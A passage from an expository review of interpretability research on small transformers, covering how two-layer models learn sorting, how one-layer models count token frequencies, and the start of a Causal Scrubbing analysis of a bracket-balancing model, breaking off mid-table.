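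In a two-stage model, both heads search for the next number, and the second is more reliable. At gaps of average size, the second head attends to the correct number about 99.5% of the time and the first head about 86%. The second head gets its information almost entirely from the first feed-forward layer, which processes the first head's output. Gatmiry and colleagues tested this by recomputing the second head's attention from that layer's output alone, without the token's embedding or the first head's output. In 13 two-stage models, the attention pattern barely changed, and accuracy on whole lists fell by at most 0.05%. Two other models, both with a vocabulary of 1,024, also used the rest of the residual stream.

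A related test deleted intermediate results from 17 two-stage models after later components had used them. Deleting the first head's output from the residual stream, once the first feed-forward layer had used it, left at least 98.5% of outputs unchanged in every model. Deleting the first feed-forward layer's output just before the final readout changed few outputs in 12 models, so in these models information passes from one component to the next and the earlier results are no longer needed. The same deletion changed more than half of the outputs in the other five, where the first feed-forward layer also contributes directly to the answer.

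### Small gaps and large gaps

Each layer's contribution in a two-stage model varies between predictions. As the gap to the next number grows, the first head shifts attention from the unsorted list to the separator and to numbers the model has already output, none of which can be the answer.

Ablation shows a similar pattern. Without the second attention layer, most two-stage models still get every prediction right when the gap is 1 but fail on almost every complete list. A minority lose accuracy even at a gap of 1. "Two-stage" therefore describes a family of solutions that differ in how well the first layer can handle small gaps alone.

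The size of the current number also matters, so a division of labour by gap size alone is a simplification. In one analysis without the second attention layer, accuracy at a gap of 1 was close to chance for small current numbers, rose steeply around 150 and approached 100% above about 250. At a gap of 10 it levelled off at about 70%, and at a gap of 50 it stayed near zero for all numbers. Small current numbers may be harder partly because more of the listed numbers are above them, so attention may be spread over more candidates.

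Gatmiry and colleagues also redirected the heads' attention in 23 two-stage models they had trained on lists of 32 numbers with a vocabulary of 512. In one intervention, they forced the first head to attend to a chosen number but left the second head's input unchanged, so the change could affect the output only by a route that bypasses the second head. In the other, they forced the second head to attend to the chosen number. An intervention succeeded if the model output that number.

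At a gap of 1, the success rates varied widely between models, and on about 20% of inputs either intervention alone was enough. Gatmiry and colleagues compare this to a vote between the two routes. At a gap of 10, redirecting the first head worked much less often, and at 20 it almost never worked. Redirecting the second head worked nearly every time at both gaps. The mean gap in such lists is 15.5 ($513/33$), so the second head controls the answer even at gaps only slightly above average.

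However, forcing all of a head's attention onto one arbitrary number creates a situation that rarely occurs in the model. The experiment shows which route can determine the output, but it is weaker evidence of how much each route normally contributes.

### An upper bound from the first head

The first head can help the second even when it attends to the wrong number. If the current number is 40 and the first head attends to 58, the next number in sorted order is at most 58. The second head then only has to find the smallest listed number between 41 and 58. Its scores must fall steadily within this window but can be irregular elsewhere. Gatmiry and colleagues call this property windowed monotonicity and the information from the first head a hint.

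To look for such a hint in the weights, they considered the simplified case in which the first head attends to exactly one number from each position. The second head's score then depends on four numbers:

$$s(z,x,t,y) = q(z,x)^{\top}\,k(t,y).$$

Here $z$ is the current number and $t$ is a number the second head might attend to. The first head has attended to $x$ from the position of $z$, and to $y$ from the position of $t$. If the first head supplies an upper bound for the current search, the second head's scores should depend on $x$ but not on $y$. The weights are consistent with this, since changing $y$ has almost no effect on the scores, while increasing $x$ produces a band of high scores between $z$ and $x$. Within these bands, the second head's scores are visibly smoother than those of the first head, which are noisy across the whole vocabulary.

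In a further experiment, Gatmiry and colleagues kept the current number at 250 and forced the first head to attend to various larger numbers. Averaged over the 23 models, the second head's top-ranked number usually lay between 250 and the first head's target. It rose with the target but levelled off at about 300. They suggest that the second head limits the influence of distant targets because such targets are probably very rare in training. They also calculated that when the first head divides its attention equally among two, three or four numbers, the second head follows the smallest of them rather than their average. This suits the task because the next number is always the smallest candidate.

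These results show that the first head's target influences where the second head attends. The idea that this influence makes the second head more accurate remains a hypothesis. The effect also breaks down when the target is very close to the current number, as the next number usually is in long lists. Gatmiry and colleagues therefore use the hint to explain performance at the training length and at moderately longer lengths. For very long lists, they rely mainly on the first layer's ability to handle small gaps.

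### Why longer lists separate the two solutions

If the vocabulary stays the same, a longer list has, on average, smaller gaps between neighboring values in sorted order. Suppose a list is drawn at random, without repeats, from the numbers 1 to 256 and contains some number $x$ below 256. In a list of 16, the other 15 numbers come from the remaining 255, so the chance that $x+1$ is also in the list is $15/255$, or about 6%. In a list of 128 the chance is $127/255$, or about 50%, and a list of 256 contains every number, so every gap is 1.

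A single gap of 1 is not especially rare in training, although Gatmiry and colleagues describe small gaps as rare. A list of 16 contains 0.94 such gaps on average, or about 3,800 per batch of 4,096 lists. Several listed numbers lie close together much less often. Of the ten numbers directly above $x$, a list of 16 contains 0.6 on average, and a list of 128 contains 5. A model can thus learn to tell one nearby candidate from distant ones but get little practice telling five nearby ones apart.

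Gatmiry and colleagues tested models trained on lists of 32 numbers on the extreme case of crowding, shuffled runs of 32 consecutive numbers, which make up only about one in $10^{39}$ random lists. Two-stage models got every output right. Single-stage models got 89% of outputs right, which would leave only about 3% of lists free of errors if the errors were independent. But single-stage models trained on lists of 64 sorted a run of 64 consecutive numbers perfectly. A single attention stage can therefore learn to handle crowded lists if they are common enough in training.

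Every model can handle gaps up to a certain size and fails abruptly beyond it. This limit is lower for models trained on longer lists, because longer lists contain fewer large gaps. Two-stage models usually have a higher limit than single-stage models trained on lists of the same length.

The candidate sets also grow with list length. Gatmiry and colleagues counted a position as a candidate if it received more than 4% of a head's attention. At the training length, both heads of a two-stage model average about 1.5 candidates, and the first head of a single-stage model averages about 3.6. At eight times the training length, the first head averages 3.1 candidates in two-stage models and 8.7 in single-stage models. The second head of a two-stage model spreads its attention faster than the first as lists get longer, and reaches about 6 candidates at 16 times the training length.

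Some spreading is a general property of softmax. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) proves that in a transformer with a finite vocabulary, every attention weight shrinks towards zero as the number of items grows without limit. A list without repeats cannot be longer than the vocabulary, so these sorters do not reach that limit. But adding more numbers close to the right one has a similar effect, which a narrower search window can counteract.

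In earlier work, *Neural Execution Engines*, Yan, Swersky and colleagues (2020) trained transformers to sort lists of up to eight numbers and found two problems. The models confused close values such as 53 and 54, and their attention became blurred on lists longer than eight, with accuracy falling below 10% at 100 numbers. With a learned mask that hides the numbers already sorted, the model sorted lists of 100 without error. According to Gatmiry and colleagues, the two problems are related because longer lists contain more close values.

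However, a second attention stage does not guarantee length generalisation. In *Improving Length-Generalization in Transformers via Task Hinting*, Awasthi and Gupta (2023) examined a two-layer sorter whose activations after the second attention layer pointed to both the current number and the next one. The last feed-forward layer then removed the current number. Gatmiry and colleagues consider this similar to their two-stage solution, but Awasthi and Gupta's sorters with ordinary training got less than 1% of lists of 100 right. Differences between the set-ups could explain the failure. Awasthi and Gupta allowed repeated numbers, and 80% of their training lists had only two to five numbers. Multiplying the attention scores by a learned constant times the logarithm of the list length, which sharpens attention on longer lists, raised their accuracy at length 100 from 0 to 45%. This supports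 the view that blurred attention is part of the problem.

Gatmiry and colleagues also found that short training lists weaken the two-stage solution. They trained 50 models at each of several list lengths, with a vocabulary of 256. At training lengths of 16 or more, every two-stage model sorted lists of up to 256 numbers almost perfectly. Below 16, none sorted them perfectly, and results varied from seed to seed. Among two-stage models trained on lists of four, those whose first head attended more to the input at gaps of 1 did better on lists of 256 (correlation 0.77), as did those with smaller candidate sets. Both correlations fit the proposed explanation, but neither shows that changing a model's attention pattern would improve its sorting.

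### What selects the solution

The initialisation scale is the standard deviation of the random initial weights. Gatmiry and colleagues set it separately for each layer and trained 100 models per setting, with lists of 16 items and a vocabulary of 128. In other experiments, they varied the vocabulary size, or varied the embedding width with the vocabulary fixed at 256.

| What varied | Value | Share of two-stage models |
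|---|---|---|
| Initialisation scale of layers 1 and 2 | 0.010 and 0.010 | 26% |
| | 0.010 and 0.013 | 100% |
| | 0.012 and 0.010 | 0% |
| Vocabulary size | 64 | Almost none |
| | 512 | Most |
| Embedding width | 32 | 100% |
| | 80 | 0% |

The steering experiment is causal evidence, because increasing one layer's initial weights by 20 or 30% is enough to override the effect of the seed. Gatmiry and colleagues suggest that a layer with larger initial weights also receives larger gradients and develops structure sooner. If the first layer learns to sort before the second has started learning, little error remains for the second to learn from. This would explain why the second head of a single-stage model hardly ever attends to the right number, but it is a conjecture about how training proceeds.

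A study of another task suggests that the component with the largest initial weights does not always prevail. Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, trained three-layer transformers to continue a repeated pattern. Any two of the three layers can do this together, and the initial weights determine which pair does. Layers 2 and 3 tend to do it when the connection between them starts out strong. But layers 1 and 2 seem to need a strong initial connection both between themselves and between layers 2 and 3. Musat and colleagues think that the connection between layers 2 and 3 helps layers 1 and 2 indirectly, by suppressing the third possible pair, layers 1 and 3.

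This simple explanation does not cover all the effects of initialisation scale in the sorters either. When both layers have the same very small scale, each solution appears in about half the models. When both have a very large scale, almost all models are single-stage. In between, the share of single-stage models goes up and down in a way the paper describes as less predictable. Steering too strongly can also weaken generalisation. With a scale of 0.013 in the second layer, all 100 models were two-stage, but some of them generalised less well to longer lists. The worst model relied more on its second layer than two-stage models normally do, and its layers were less specialised by gap size.

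Vocabulary size and embedding width have opposite effects on the share of two-stage models. With a larger vocabulary, neighbouring numbers may be harder for a single head to distinguish, while a wider embedding leaves more room to keep them apart. Gatmiry and colleagues infer that models use the second layer when the task is hard relative to their capacity. The share of two-stage models shows no consistent trend as the training lists get longer.

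At a vocabulary of 256, the two solutions are equally common at a width of about 61. At a width of either 32 or 80, all the models that learned to sort have the same type of solution. The seed therefore affects which solution a model learns only within a limited range of conditions. Someone who trained only wider or narrower models could have run dozens of seeds and concluded that two-layer transformers always sort in the same way. Seeds can also matter in other tasks, such as addition, where *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports that accuracy splits into two groups across seeds.

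### Spare layers and spare heads

Four-layer models learn a wider range of solutions. Gatmiry and colleagues trained 50 of them with the same initialisation scale in every layer. All 50 needed at least their first two attention layers to sort, and some needed the first three or all four. When they halved the initial scale of layers 2 to 4 and retrained from the same 50 seeds, 14 models needed only the first attention layer. These 14 failed on longer lists, while the models that used two or more layers succeeded.

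The paper does not work out the mechanisms of the deeper solutions in detail. A brief look showed no clear division of labour by gap size, and the candidate sets did not shrink from layer to layer. The account of the two-stage solution therefore does not obviously extend to models with three or four attention layers.

In all 20 one-layer models with two heads, removing either head destroyed most of the accuracy, even though each head was large enough to sort by itself. The same was true of two-layer models with two heads per layer, except those that did not need the second layer. Whether a model uses a spare layer depends on its seed, but with two or three heads per layer, the model needs every head in the layers it uses. Dispensable heads became more common only with four or eight heads per layer.

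This is compatible with the one-head sorting that Urdshals and Urdshals found, which arose mostly on lists with more uniform gaps. Gatmiry and colleagues do not report whether their two-head models divide the vocabulary.

The second head also removes the failure on long lists. Models with two heads per layer generalised to longer lists at every width and initialisation scale that Gatmiry and colleagues tried, whether or not they used their second layer. One-layer models also generalised with two heads, but not with one. The main result, that only two-stage solutions generalise to longer lists, therefore holds only for models with one head per layer. The actual requirement may be a second head somewhere in the network. Gatmiry and colleagues do not explain how two heads in the same layer avoid the failure. The heads run in parallel, so they cannot use the hint mechanism.

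### Finding the minimum and giving change

Gatmiry and colleagues repeated the experiment with two related tasks, choosing the vocabulary and the initialisation scale so that both solutions would be about equally common. The proportions in these tasks therefore don't show which solution training would normally produce more often.

In the first task, the model outputs only the smallest number in a list. The training lists contain 16 numbers between 1 and 4,096, and numbers may repeat. Some models again work without the second attention layer and others depend on it, but in this task the single-stage models generalise better to longer lists. This seems to be because the two solutions fail on different inputs. Two-stage models do badly when many numbers are close to the minimum. Single-stage models do better on such lists but worse on lists with duplicates.

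The authors suggest an explanation for the trouble with duplicates. If the minimum has the attention score $a_1$ and each of $n$ copies of the next number has the score $a_2$, the minimum receives more attention than all the copies together only if

$$e^{a_1} > n\,e^{a_2}, \quad\text{that is,}\quad a_1 - a_2 > \ln n.$$

With 15 copies, the minimum needs a lead of 2.7. An extra layer may make such a lead easier to produce, though Gatmiry and colleagues have not tested this.

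Longer lists make near-misses much more common than duplicates. On average, about 0.4 other numbers lie within 100 of the minimum in a list of 16, and about 6 do in a list of 256. But any given number in a list of 256 has only about a 6% chance of having a duplicate. The two-stage solution is therefore weak on the inputs that become more common as lists grow. In sorting, the single-stage solution is the one that does poorly on crowded lists, so longer lists favour the two-stage solution. Gatmiry and colleagues conclude that the number of layers a solution uses does not by itself predict how well it generalises, contrary to the common expectation that simpler solutions generalise better.

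The other task is to give change by a greedy rule. Given a set of coin values and an amount, the model must repeatedly subtract the largest coin that fits. With coins of 2, 5 and 12 and an amount of 19, it should output the remainders 7, 2 and 0. Each step requires finding the largest coin that is no greater than the current amount, which is nearly the mirror image of a sorting step. Each set used in training contains eight coins.

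Here, when Gatmiry and colleagues remove the second attention layer, accuracy varies widely across seeds, and the models do not form two clusters. Many models therefore depend on that layer only in part. Models that rely on it more tend to do better with larger sets of coins, but this correlation is weaker than the similar one in sorting.

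## Counting how often each token occurs

In the histogram task, a model replaces each token in a sequence with the number of times that token occurs, so A B D D B B becomes 1 3 2 2 3 3. Behrens and colleagues describe two ways for a one-layer transformer to do this. In relation-based counting, the attention layer compares each token with every other token. In inventory-based counting, the feed-forward layer stores a detector for each token of the alphabet. Small changes to the transformer's design largely determine which mechanism it can learn, whereas two-layer sorters with the same design can learn different mechanisms. Behrens and colleagues constructed weights by hand to show which variants of the transformer can use which mechanism, then trained the variants to see what they learned.

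Each model has one attention head, one feed-forward layer and no positional encoding. The head has no separate value or output matrix, so it adds up the embeddings themselves. If $x_i$ is the embedding at position $i$ and $A_{ij}$ is the weight that position $i$ gives to position $j$, the feed-forward layer receives

$$x'_i = x_i + \sum_j A_{ij}\,x_j.$$

This layer has $p$ hidden neurons and gives every possible count a score. The model outputs the count with the highest score. Below, $T$ is the number of tokens in the alphabet, $L$ is the input length, $d$ is the embedding dimension and $k$ is the correct count.

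The variants differ in where the weights $A_{ij}$ come from. In ordinary attention, they depend on dot products between tokens. In linear mixing, they are learned directly and are the same for every input, so the model cannot compare tokens at this stage. Both types come with and without softmax, and ordinary attention can also have a start-of-sequence token, which makes six variants in total.

### Relation-based counting

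Suppose every token's embedding has length 1 and the embeddings are orthogonal, meaning the dot product of any two different ones is 0. This requires at least as many dimensions as tokens ($d \ge T$). Let the start token's embedding be the sum of all the others, so its dot product with each of them is 1.

Without softmax, a position that holds a B gives weight 1 to every B and to the start token, and weight 0 to everything else. The feed-forward layer then receives

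$$x' = e_B + k\,e_B + e_{\text{start}}.$$

The dot product of this vector with $e_{\text{start}}$ is $1 + k + T$. A single hidden neuron can compute this and subtract $T+1$, which leaves the count $k$. The same neuron works for A, B and D because every token contributes equally along the direction it measures, so one hidden neuron is enough for an alphabet of any size.

The output layer still has to turn the neuron's value into a choice between the possible counts. Each count's score is a linear function of that value, with a steeper slope for higher counts. With suitable offsets, a count of 3 scores highest when the value is between 2.5 and 3.5, a count of 4 scores highest between 3.5 and 4.5, and so on.

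Relation-based counting also works without a start token if there is no softmax. In this construction, all token embeddings share a common component, which raises every attention weight. Equal tokens then have the weight $T+3$ and different tokens $T+2$, so the weights in a row add up to

$$k(T+3) + (L-k)(T+2) = k + L(T+2).$$

All inputs have the same length, so the second term is a constant that the hidden neuron can subtract. Behrens and colleagues' construction shows that a single head does not need a start token for this task, although RASP, a programming language that imitates a transformer's operations, had suggested that it does.

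### Why softmax hides the count

Softmax makes the weights in each row add up to 1, which removes the sum that the last construction relies on. For a B in A B D D B B, with a score of 1 for equal tokens and 0 for different ones, exponentiating gives $e \approx 2.72$ and 1, and the total is $3 \times 2.72 + 3 \approx 11.15$. Each B receives a weight of 0.244 and each other token 0.090. A component that all tokens share enters the mixture with a total weight of $3 \times 0.244 + 3 \times 0.090 = 1$. This total is 1 for any count, so a neuron that measures this component can't detect how many Bs there are.

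A start token restores the count. If its score is also 1, its weight is

$$a = \frac{e}{(k+1)\,e + (L-k)}.$$

The rows for the three letters then look like this:

| Position holds | Count | Weight on the start token | Weight on each equal token | Weight on each different token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.260 | 0.260 | 0.096 |
| D | 2 | 0.224 | 0.224 | 0.082 |
| B | 3 | 0.196 | 0.196 | 0.072 |

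The weight $a$ on the start token falls as the count rises. In Behrens and colleagues' construction, the hidden neuron has the value $1 + (T-1)a$. With an alphabet of 32 tokens, this is 9.07 for a count of 1, 7.93 for 2 and 7.07 for 3. The values are unevenly spaced and decrease as the count rises, but the output layer can still map each one to the right count because they are distinct.

Without a start token, some information about the count remains after the softmax. The Bs together hold 73% of the weight in their row, the Ds 58% and the A 35%. But each token's share lies along a different direction, such as $e_B$ for the Bs and $e_D$ for the Ds, so a model needs a separate detector for each token to use this information.

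### Inventory-based counting

The simplest version uses linear mixing with every weight equal to $1/L$. Every position of A B D D B B then receives the same mixture, which is 1/6 A, 3/6 B and 2/6 D. The residual stream adds one full copy of the position's own token. The feed-forward layer has one hidden neuron for each token $t$, which takes the dot product with $e_t$ and subtracts 1. If $k_t$ is the number of times that $t$ occurs, its value is

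$$z_t = \mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(\frac{k_t}{L} + [\,t = \text{own token}\,] - 1\right),$$

where the bracket is 1 if the statement in it is true and 0 otherwise.

At a B, the B neuron has the value $3/6 + 1 - 1 = 0.5$. The inputs to the A and D neurons are $1/6 - 1$ and $2/6 - 1$, both negative, so ReLU sets them to zero. Only the B neuron stays active, and multiplying its value by 6 gives the count, 3. The mixture contains the counts of all tokens, and the extra copy of B selects the right one. This method needs $T$ hidden neurons, compared with one for relation-based counting. Ordinary attention with softmax but no start token can use the same detectors, because each token's share of the weight also rises with its count.

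This strategy measures a proportion rather than a number, so it depends on every input having the same length. In *When Can Transformers Count to n?*, Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) point out that writing a sequence twice in a row doubles all the counts but leaves every average the same. A transformer with neither positional encodings nor a start token must therefore give the same answer for both sequences, and at least one answer will be wrong. The problem doesn't arise for Behrens and colleagues because they fix the length within each experiment.

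### What the trained models learned

The main experiment uses an alphabet of 32 tokens and sequences of length 10. Behrens and colleagues tried the same 14 values, between 1 and 128, for both the embedding size and the number of hidden neurons. They trained five models for every combination, or 980 for each of the six variants. They trained each model on five million new sequences. If the tokens were drawn independently, about 75% of the right answers would be 1, so they generated the sequences to make all ten counts about equally common.

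When the embedding had more than 32 dimensions, models with a start token reached or came close to 100% accuracy, with or without softmax. Models with neither a start token nor softmax did about as well with a single hidden neuron. Models with softmax but no start token approached 100% only when the embedding size and the number of hidden neurons were both at least about the size of the alphabet. These results match the predictions from the constructions. Without a start token, a model that uses softmax, as most transformers do, must be much larger to do the task than one that doesn't.

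Behrens and colleagues also looked inside a few of the best models. One, with a start token, softmax and only two hidden neurons, was 99.9% accurate. Its attention weight on the start token depended on the count, as in relation-based counting, but it gave less attention to equal tokens than to different ones, the reverse of the construction. The weight on the start token should therefore rise with the count instead of falling, which is just as useful to the feed-forward layer.

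They then tested this model's feed-forward layer on its own by feeding it artificial mixtures of the start token and two ordinary tokens, varying the start token's share. The predicted count changed with this share but not when they swapped in other ordinary tokens. This is good evidence that the layer computes the count from the start token's contribution alone.

For the inventory strategy, they examined a model with softmax attention and no start token (99.47% accurate) and one with linear mixing and softmax (100% accurate). They fed each model's feed-forward layer mixtures of B, C and D, plus an extra copy of one of the three. The prediction depended strongly on the share of the token with the extra copy and only weakly on the shares of the other two, as expected if the extra copy selects which count to read. The linear mixing table was also close to the construction, with weights of about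 0.09 on other positions and 0.16 on the position itself. The higher weight does no harm, because that position always holds the token to be counted.

These tests cover only a few models, which Behrens and colleagues chose for their high accuracy.

### Fewer dimensions than tokens

When there are fewer dimensions than tokens, the embeddings can no longer all be orthogonal. If $e_B$ and $e_D$ overlap, each D in the input slightly raises or lowers the apparent number of Bs. The model can tolerate some of this error because counts are whole numbers, so a hidden value that corresponds to 3.2 still leads to the answer 3.

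Behrens and colleagues calculated how much overlap each strategy can tolerate. Let $M$ be the largest overlap between any two embeddings, ignoring its sign. In inventory-based counting with linear mixing, the $L-k$ other tokens can shift the apparent count by up to $(L-k)M$ in either direction. The counts $k$ and $k+1$ remain distinguishable if the highest apparent value of the first is below the lowest of the second:

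$$k + (L-k)M < (k+1) - (L-k-1)M.$$

This is hardest to satisfy for $k=1$, where it requires $M < 1/(2L-3)$, or 1/17 for sequences of length 10. A classical result, the Welch bound, states how small the largest overlap between $T$ vectors of length 1 in $d$ dimensions can possibly be:

$$M \ge \sqrt{\frac{T-d}{d\,(T-1)}}.$$

Combining the two conditions gives the number of dimensions that the construction needs if the embeddings are arranged as well as the Welch bound allows. For the main experiment, the results are as follows:

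| Variant | Strategy | Hidden neurons | Tolerable overlap | Dimensions needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear mixing | Inventory | 32 | 1/17 | 29 |
| Attention without softmax | Relation | 1 | 1/17 | 30 |
| Attention without softmax | Inventory | 32 | 1/3 | 7 (8 by the formula) |

The second row requires one more dimension than the first because one dimension is reserved for the shared component. The third is far lower because the overlap between two tokens enters twice, once in the attention weight and once in the detector, so the error is proportional to $M^2$. An overlap of 0.3, for example, shrinks to 0.09. Behrens and colleagues give the threshold as 7, but their formula gives $32 \times 9/40 = 7.2$, which rounds up to 8.

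The thresholds are also optimistic, because sets of vectors that reach the Welch bound are hard to find and do not exist for every combination of $T$ and $d$. Behrens and colleagues could not construct suitable embeddings in 29 or 30 dimensions. For the third case, they built a working model by hand with 12 dimensions and a largest overlap of 0.299.

Multiplying the scores by a large constant before the softmax turns even a small difference between them into a large ratio of weights, so tokens that differ from the one being counted drop out of the mixture almost completely. The embeddings then only need to be distinguishable. Behrens and colleagues used each token's number in binary notation as its embedding, which takes $\lceil \log_2(T+1) \rceil + 2$ dimensions for $T$ tokens. They report this as 7 for 32 tokens, although the formula gives 8. Still larger constants let them reduce the number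 of dimensions to four for an alphabet of any size, but such a model needs extremely precise arithmetic.

The trained models that needed the fewest dimensions used softmax, and they needed about as many as the binary construction. No trained model reached a solution with four dimensions. Many variants reached almost perfect accuracy with fewer dimensions than tokens, but attention without softmax tended to overcount when embeddings were small. Training also adapted the embeddings to the limited number of dimensions. When Behrens and colleagues froze the embeddings at random values, accuracy fell in models with fewer dimensions than tokens, especially those with softmax and a start token.

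The predictions held for alphabets of 15 and 64 tokens, but not for long sequences. At length 15, the models did slightly worse than at length 10. At length 30, with the same amount of training, they fell far short of what the constructions show is possible. Behrens and colleagues suspect that the larger number of possible inputs makes the task harder to learn.

### Limits for long inputs and large vocabularies

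Yehudai and colleagues studied how these requirements grow. In their query-count task, the model only has to report how often the last token occurs, so the answer for a a b b a c c d a is 4. They analyse two solutions, which correspond closely to the two strategies in the histogram task.

The histogram solution averages all the embeddings and picks out the entry for the last token, much like inventory-based counting. It is exact if there are at least as many dimensions as distinct tokens. If there are at least twice as many distinct tokens as dimensions, every choice of embeddings gives an error of at least order $\sqrt{L}$ on some inputs, where $L$ is the input length. The proof uses an input in which half the tokens equal the last one and the other half are copies of one other token whose embedding overlaps with that of the last token. With $d$ dimensions, some pair of tokens has an overlap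 of at least $1/\sqrt{2d-1}$, and every copy adds the same error. With 50 dimensions and an input of length 50, the error is at least $25/\sqrt{99} \approx 2.5$, and an error of one half can already change the answer.

This agrees with Behrens and colleagues' result for linear mixing, where a model needs at least 29 of 32 dimensions at sequence length 10. By the same formula, it would need all 32 at length 30.

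The other solution, CountAttend, corresponds to relation-based counting. The last token attends almost only to tokens equal to itself, so each of the $k$ copies receives a weight of about $1/k$. A positional encoding marks the last token, which lets the model extract that token's own weight. The last token serves the same purpose as the start token in the histogram models. CountAttend needs only slightly more than $\log T$ dimensions, but the attention scores for equal tokens must exceed the other scores by about $\ln(2L)/(1-J)$, where $J$ is the largest overlap between embeddings. For $L = 100$ tokens, this margin is 5.3 if the embeddings don't overlap and 10.6 if $J$ is one half.

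The feed-forward layer then has to turn $1/k$ back into $k$. This gets harder as the count grows, because $1/49$ and $1/50$ differ by only 0.0004. Yehudai and colleagues prove that if the feed-forward layer has one hidden layer, it needs a number of neurons proportional to $L$ to do this accurately enough.

That seems to contradict Behrens and colleagues, whose relation-based models need only one hidden neuron for any length. The results differ because Yehudai and colleagues require the network to output the count as a number, so the hidden neurons must compute the curve $1/x$ piece by piece. Behrens and colleagues' models instead have a separate output score for each possible count, and choosing the highest score replaces that computation. These models still grow with the largest possible count, but in the output layer rather than the hidden layer.

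Yehudai and colleagues also derive a bound for transformers with any number of layers. If there are many tokens and few dimensions, at least two tokens must have very similar embeddings. Consider $N$ copies of one of these tokens, followed by either the same token or its near-twin. The correct answers differ by $N$, but the inputs are almost identical, so the network can only get both right if its weights strongly amplify small differences. With $H$ heads per layer, $\ell$ layers, embeddings no longer than $R$, and limits $K_1$ and $K_2$ on how much the value matrices and feed-forward layers can amplify a difference, the error on some such input is at least

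$$\frac{N}{2} - \frac{(H K_1 K_2)^{\ell}\,R}{T^{1/d} - 1}.$$

As the vocabulary grows with everything else fixed, the second term shrinks and the guaranteed error approaches $N/2$. But the proof assumes that the last position can attend only to identical tokens, and so must attend to them equally. If it can also attend to itself or to a start token, large attention scores can separate two tokens with nearly identical embeddings before the feed-forward layer. Behrens and colleagues' four-dimensional construction does this, so the bound does not obviously apply to it, but it needs very large scores and high precision.

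Yehudai and colleagues trained small transformers with 16, 32 or 64 dimensions on vocabularies of 16 to 512 tokens, with five seeds per setting. The error rose steadily with vocabulary size until it matched that of always guessing the average count. Models with larger embeddings, or with more layers and heads, reached that level at larger vocabularies. Yehudai and colleagues describe a sharp transition at the point where the vocabulary outgrows the embedding, but their account of the curves suggests that accuracy declines gradually. All models trained for 3,000 steps, so part of the decline may reflect slow learning rather than a hard limit.

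Models trained on sequences of length 50 also failed on longer ones. This is weak evidence about counting, because the models learned a separate vector for each position, which makes it hard to generalise to longer sequences in any task.

### How often each strategy recurs

Behrens and colleagues trained five models per setting and report the spread of their final accuracy, which shows how reliably training succeeds. The spread reflects both the random initial weights and the randomness of training. It was largest in models with a start token and softmax that had fewer dimensions and fewer hidden neurons than tokens. Some of these models came fairly close to 100% accuracy, but others with the same settings and a different seed did much worse.

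The spread doesn't directly show whether the successful runs share a mechanism, but the design of several variants partly answers that question. A model with linear mixing can't compare tokens in its mixing layer, and a model with one hidden neuron has too few neurons for 32 detectors. If such a model counts correctly, it presumably uses the one remaining strategy, whatever the seed. But this assumes that there are only two strategies, which Behrens and colleagues did not prove.

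A model could use either strategy if its attention supports relation-based counting and it has enough hidden neurons for a full inventory. To find out which one such models use, Behrens and colleagues examined the singular values of $W_1$, the matrix that feeds the hidden neurons. These values measure how strongly the layer responds to each of a set of independent directions. An inventory of 32 tokens should produce 32 large values, while relation-based counting should produce a single dominant one.

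Models that can only use an inventory had 32 singular values that stood out from the rest. In models that can use either strategy, the largest value was often far above the others, but there was also a small drop after the 32nd. These models may combine the two strategies, or they may rely on one and retain traces of the other. Behrens and colleagues leave the question open. Removing the dominant direction and measuring the remaining accuracy would be a more direct test, but they do not report one. They did find that, in the best runs, the accuracy of models using attention without softmax fell from 100% to 99% when they had enough hidden neurons for an inventory, so being able to use one did not help.

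They also trained two-layer models and found similar results, although the range of sizes that allowed perfect accuracy grew slightly. They infer that two-layer models do not necessarily count differently. But their evidence is only accuracy, and accuracy at the training length also failed to distinguish single-stage from two-stage sorters. In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, Gopalani and Hu (2025) also trained a two-layer transformer with one head per layer on the histogram task. They describe only the first layer's attention pattern as consistent and interpretable across runs.

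Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026), in *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, trained a different kind of transformer, whose components must settle on discrete choices. One can convert the finished model into Python code and read its mechanism directly. Their histogram models handle sequences of one to seven tokens from an alphabet of six. In the code of one such model, a position that holds a 4 selects every position that holds a 4 and counts the matches. This is relation-based counting, and the model needs no start token because its attention sums instead of averaging.

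The program was right on every sequence in its test sample, but it answered 6 when given seven copies of 4. It counted the copies correctly but could not output 7, because the training data never contained that count. The sample missed this error because only one in 46,656 random sequences of length seven consists of a single repeated token. A second model with the same design but a different seed failed on 42 of the 335,922 possible inputs. In 36 of these the highest count was 6, which the model could output, so the inability to output 7 cannot explain all the errors.

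Lee and colleagues then added more examples with high counts and retrained the model with five seeds. All five retrained models were correct on every possible input, which is unusually strong evidence of reliable behaviour. However, the same programs solved a harder counting task with only some seeds.

A program can give correct answers and have readable code, yet rely on more than its main counting rule. Lee and colleagues traced one of the five retrained models on seven copies of 4. The count of 7 favoured the answer 6 by about 16 points in the final scores. The model answered 7 because a later operation summed the counts at all seven positions to 49, which favoured 7 by about 90 points. They did not trace the other four models on this input, so it is unknown whether all five reach the same answers by the same steps.

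## One bracket checker, explained and tested

*Causal Scrubbing* (2022), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, introduced a method for testing explanations of neural networks and tried it on one small transformer that checks whether a string of brackets is balanced, or correctly nested. Redwood had already analysed the model by other means and had a detailed account of how it worked, but the test showed that this account was incomplete.

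The model has three layers with two attention heads each and no causal mask. It reads strings of up to 40 brackets and gives its answer at position 0, which holds a start token. The team trained it on 100,000 labelled strings. About 92% were random strings with an even number of brackets, and the rest were special cases, such as strings of odd length, and strings that had been hard for other models. The team tested their explanation of the model only on the random strings, about 26% of which are balanced. The model classifies 99.99% of the random strings correctly but does poorly on the hard ones.

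### The proposed algorithm

A string of brackets can be checked from right to left by tracking a depth that starts at 0, rises by 1 at each closing bracket and falls by 1 at each opening bracket. The string is balanced if the depth never falls below 0 and ends at 0. Checking from left to right would work equally well with the signs reversed. The team thinks this model works from the right because it gives its answer at the far left.

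Because attention heads compute averages, the proposed algorithm uses proportions. Let $p_i$ be the share of opening brackets among all brackets from position $i$ to the right-hand end. The depth is 0 when this share is exactly one half, and negative when it is larger. A balanced string therefore satisfies

$$p_1 = \tfrac{1}{2} \quad\text{and}\quad p_i \le \tfrac{1}{2} \text{ for every } i.$$

The first condition is the equal-count test, and the team calls the second the horizon test. Here are both quantities for a balanced string, (())(), and an unbalanced one,)(():

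| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
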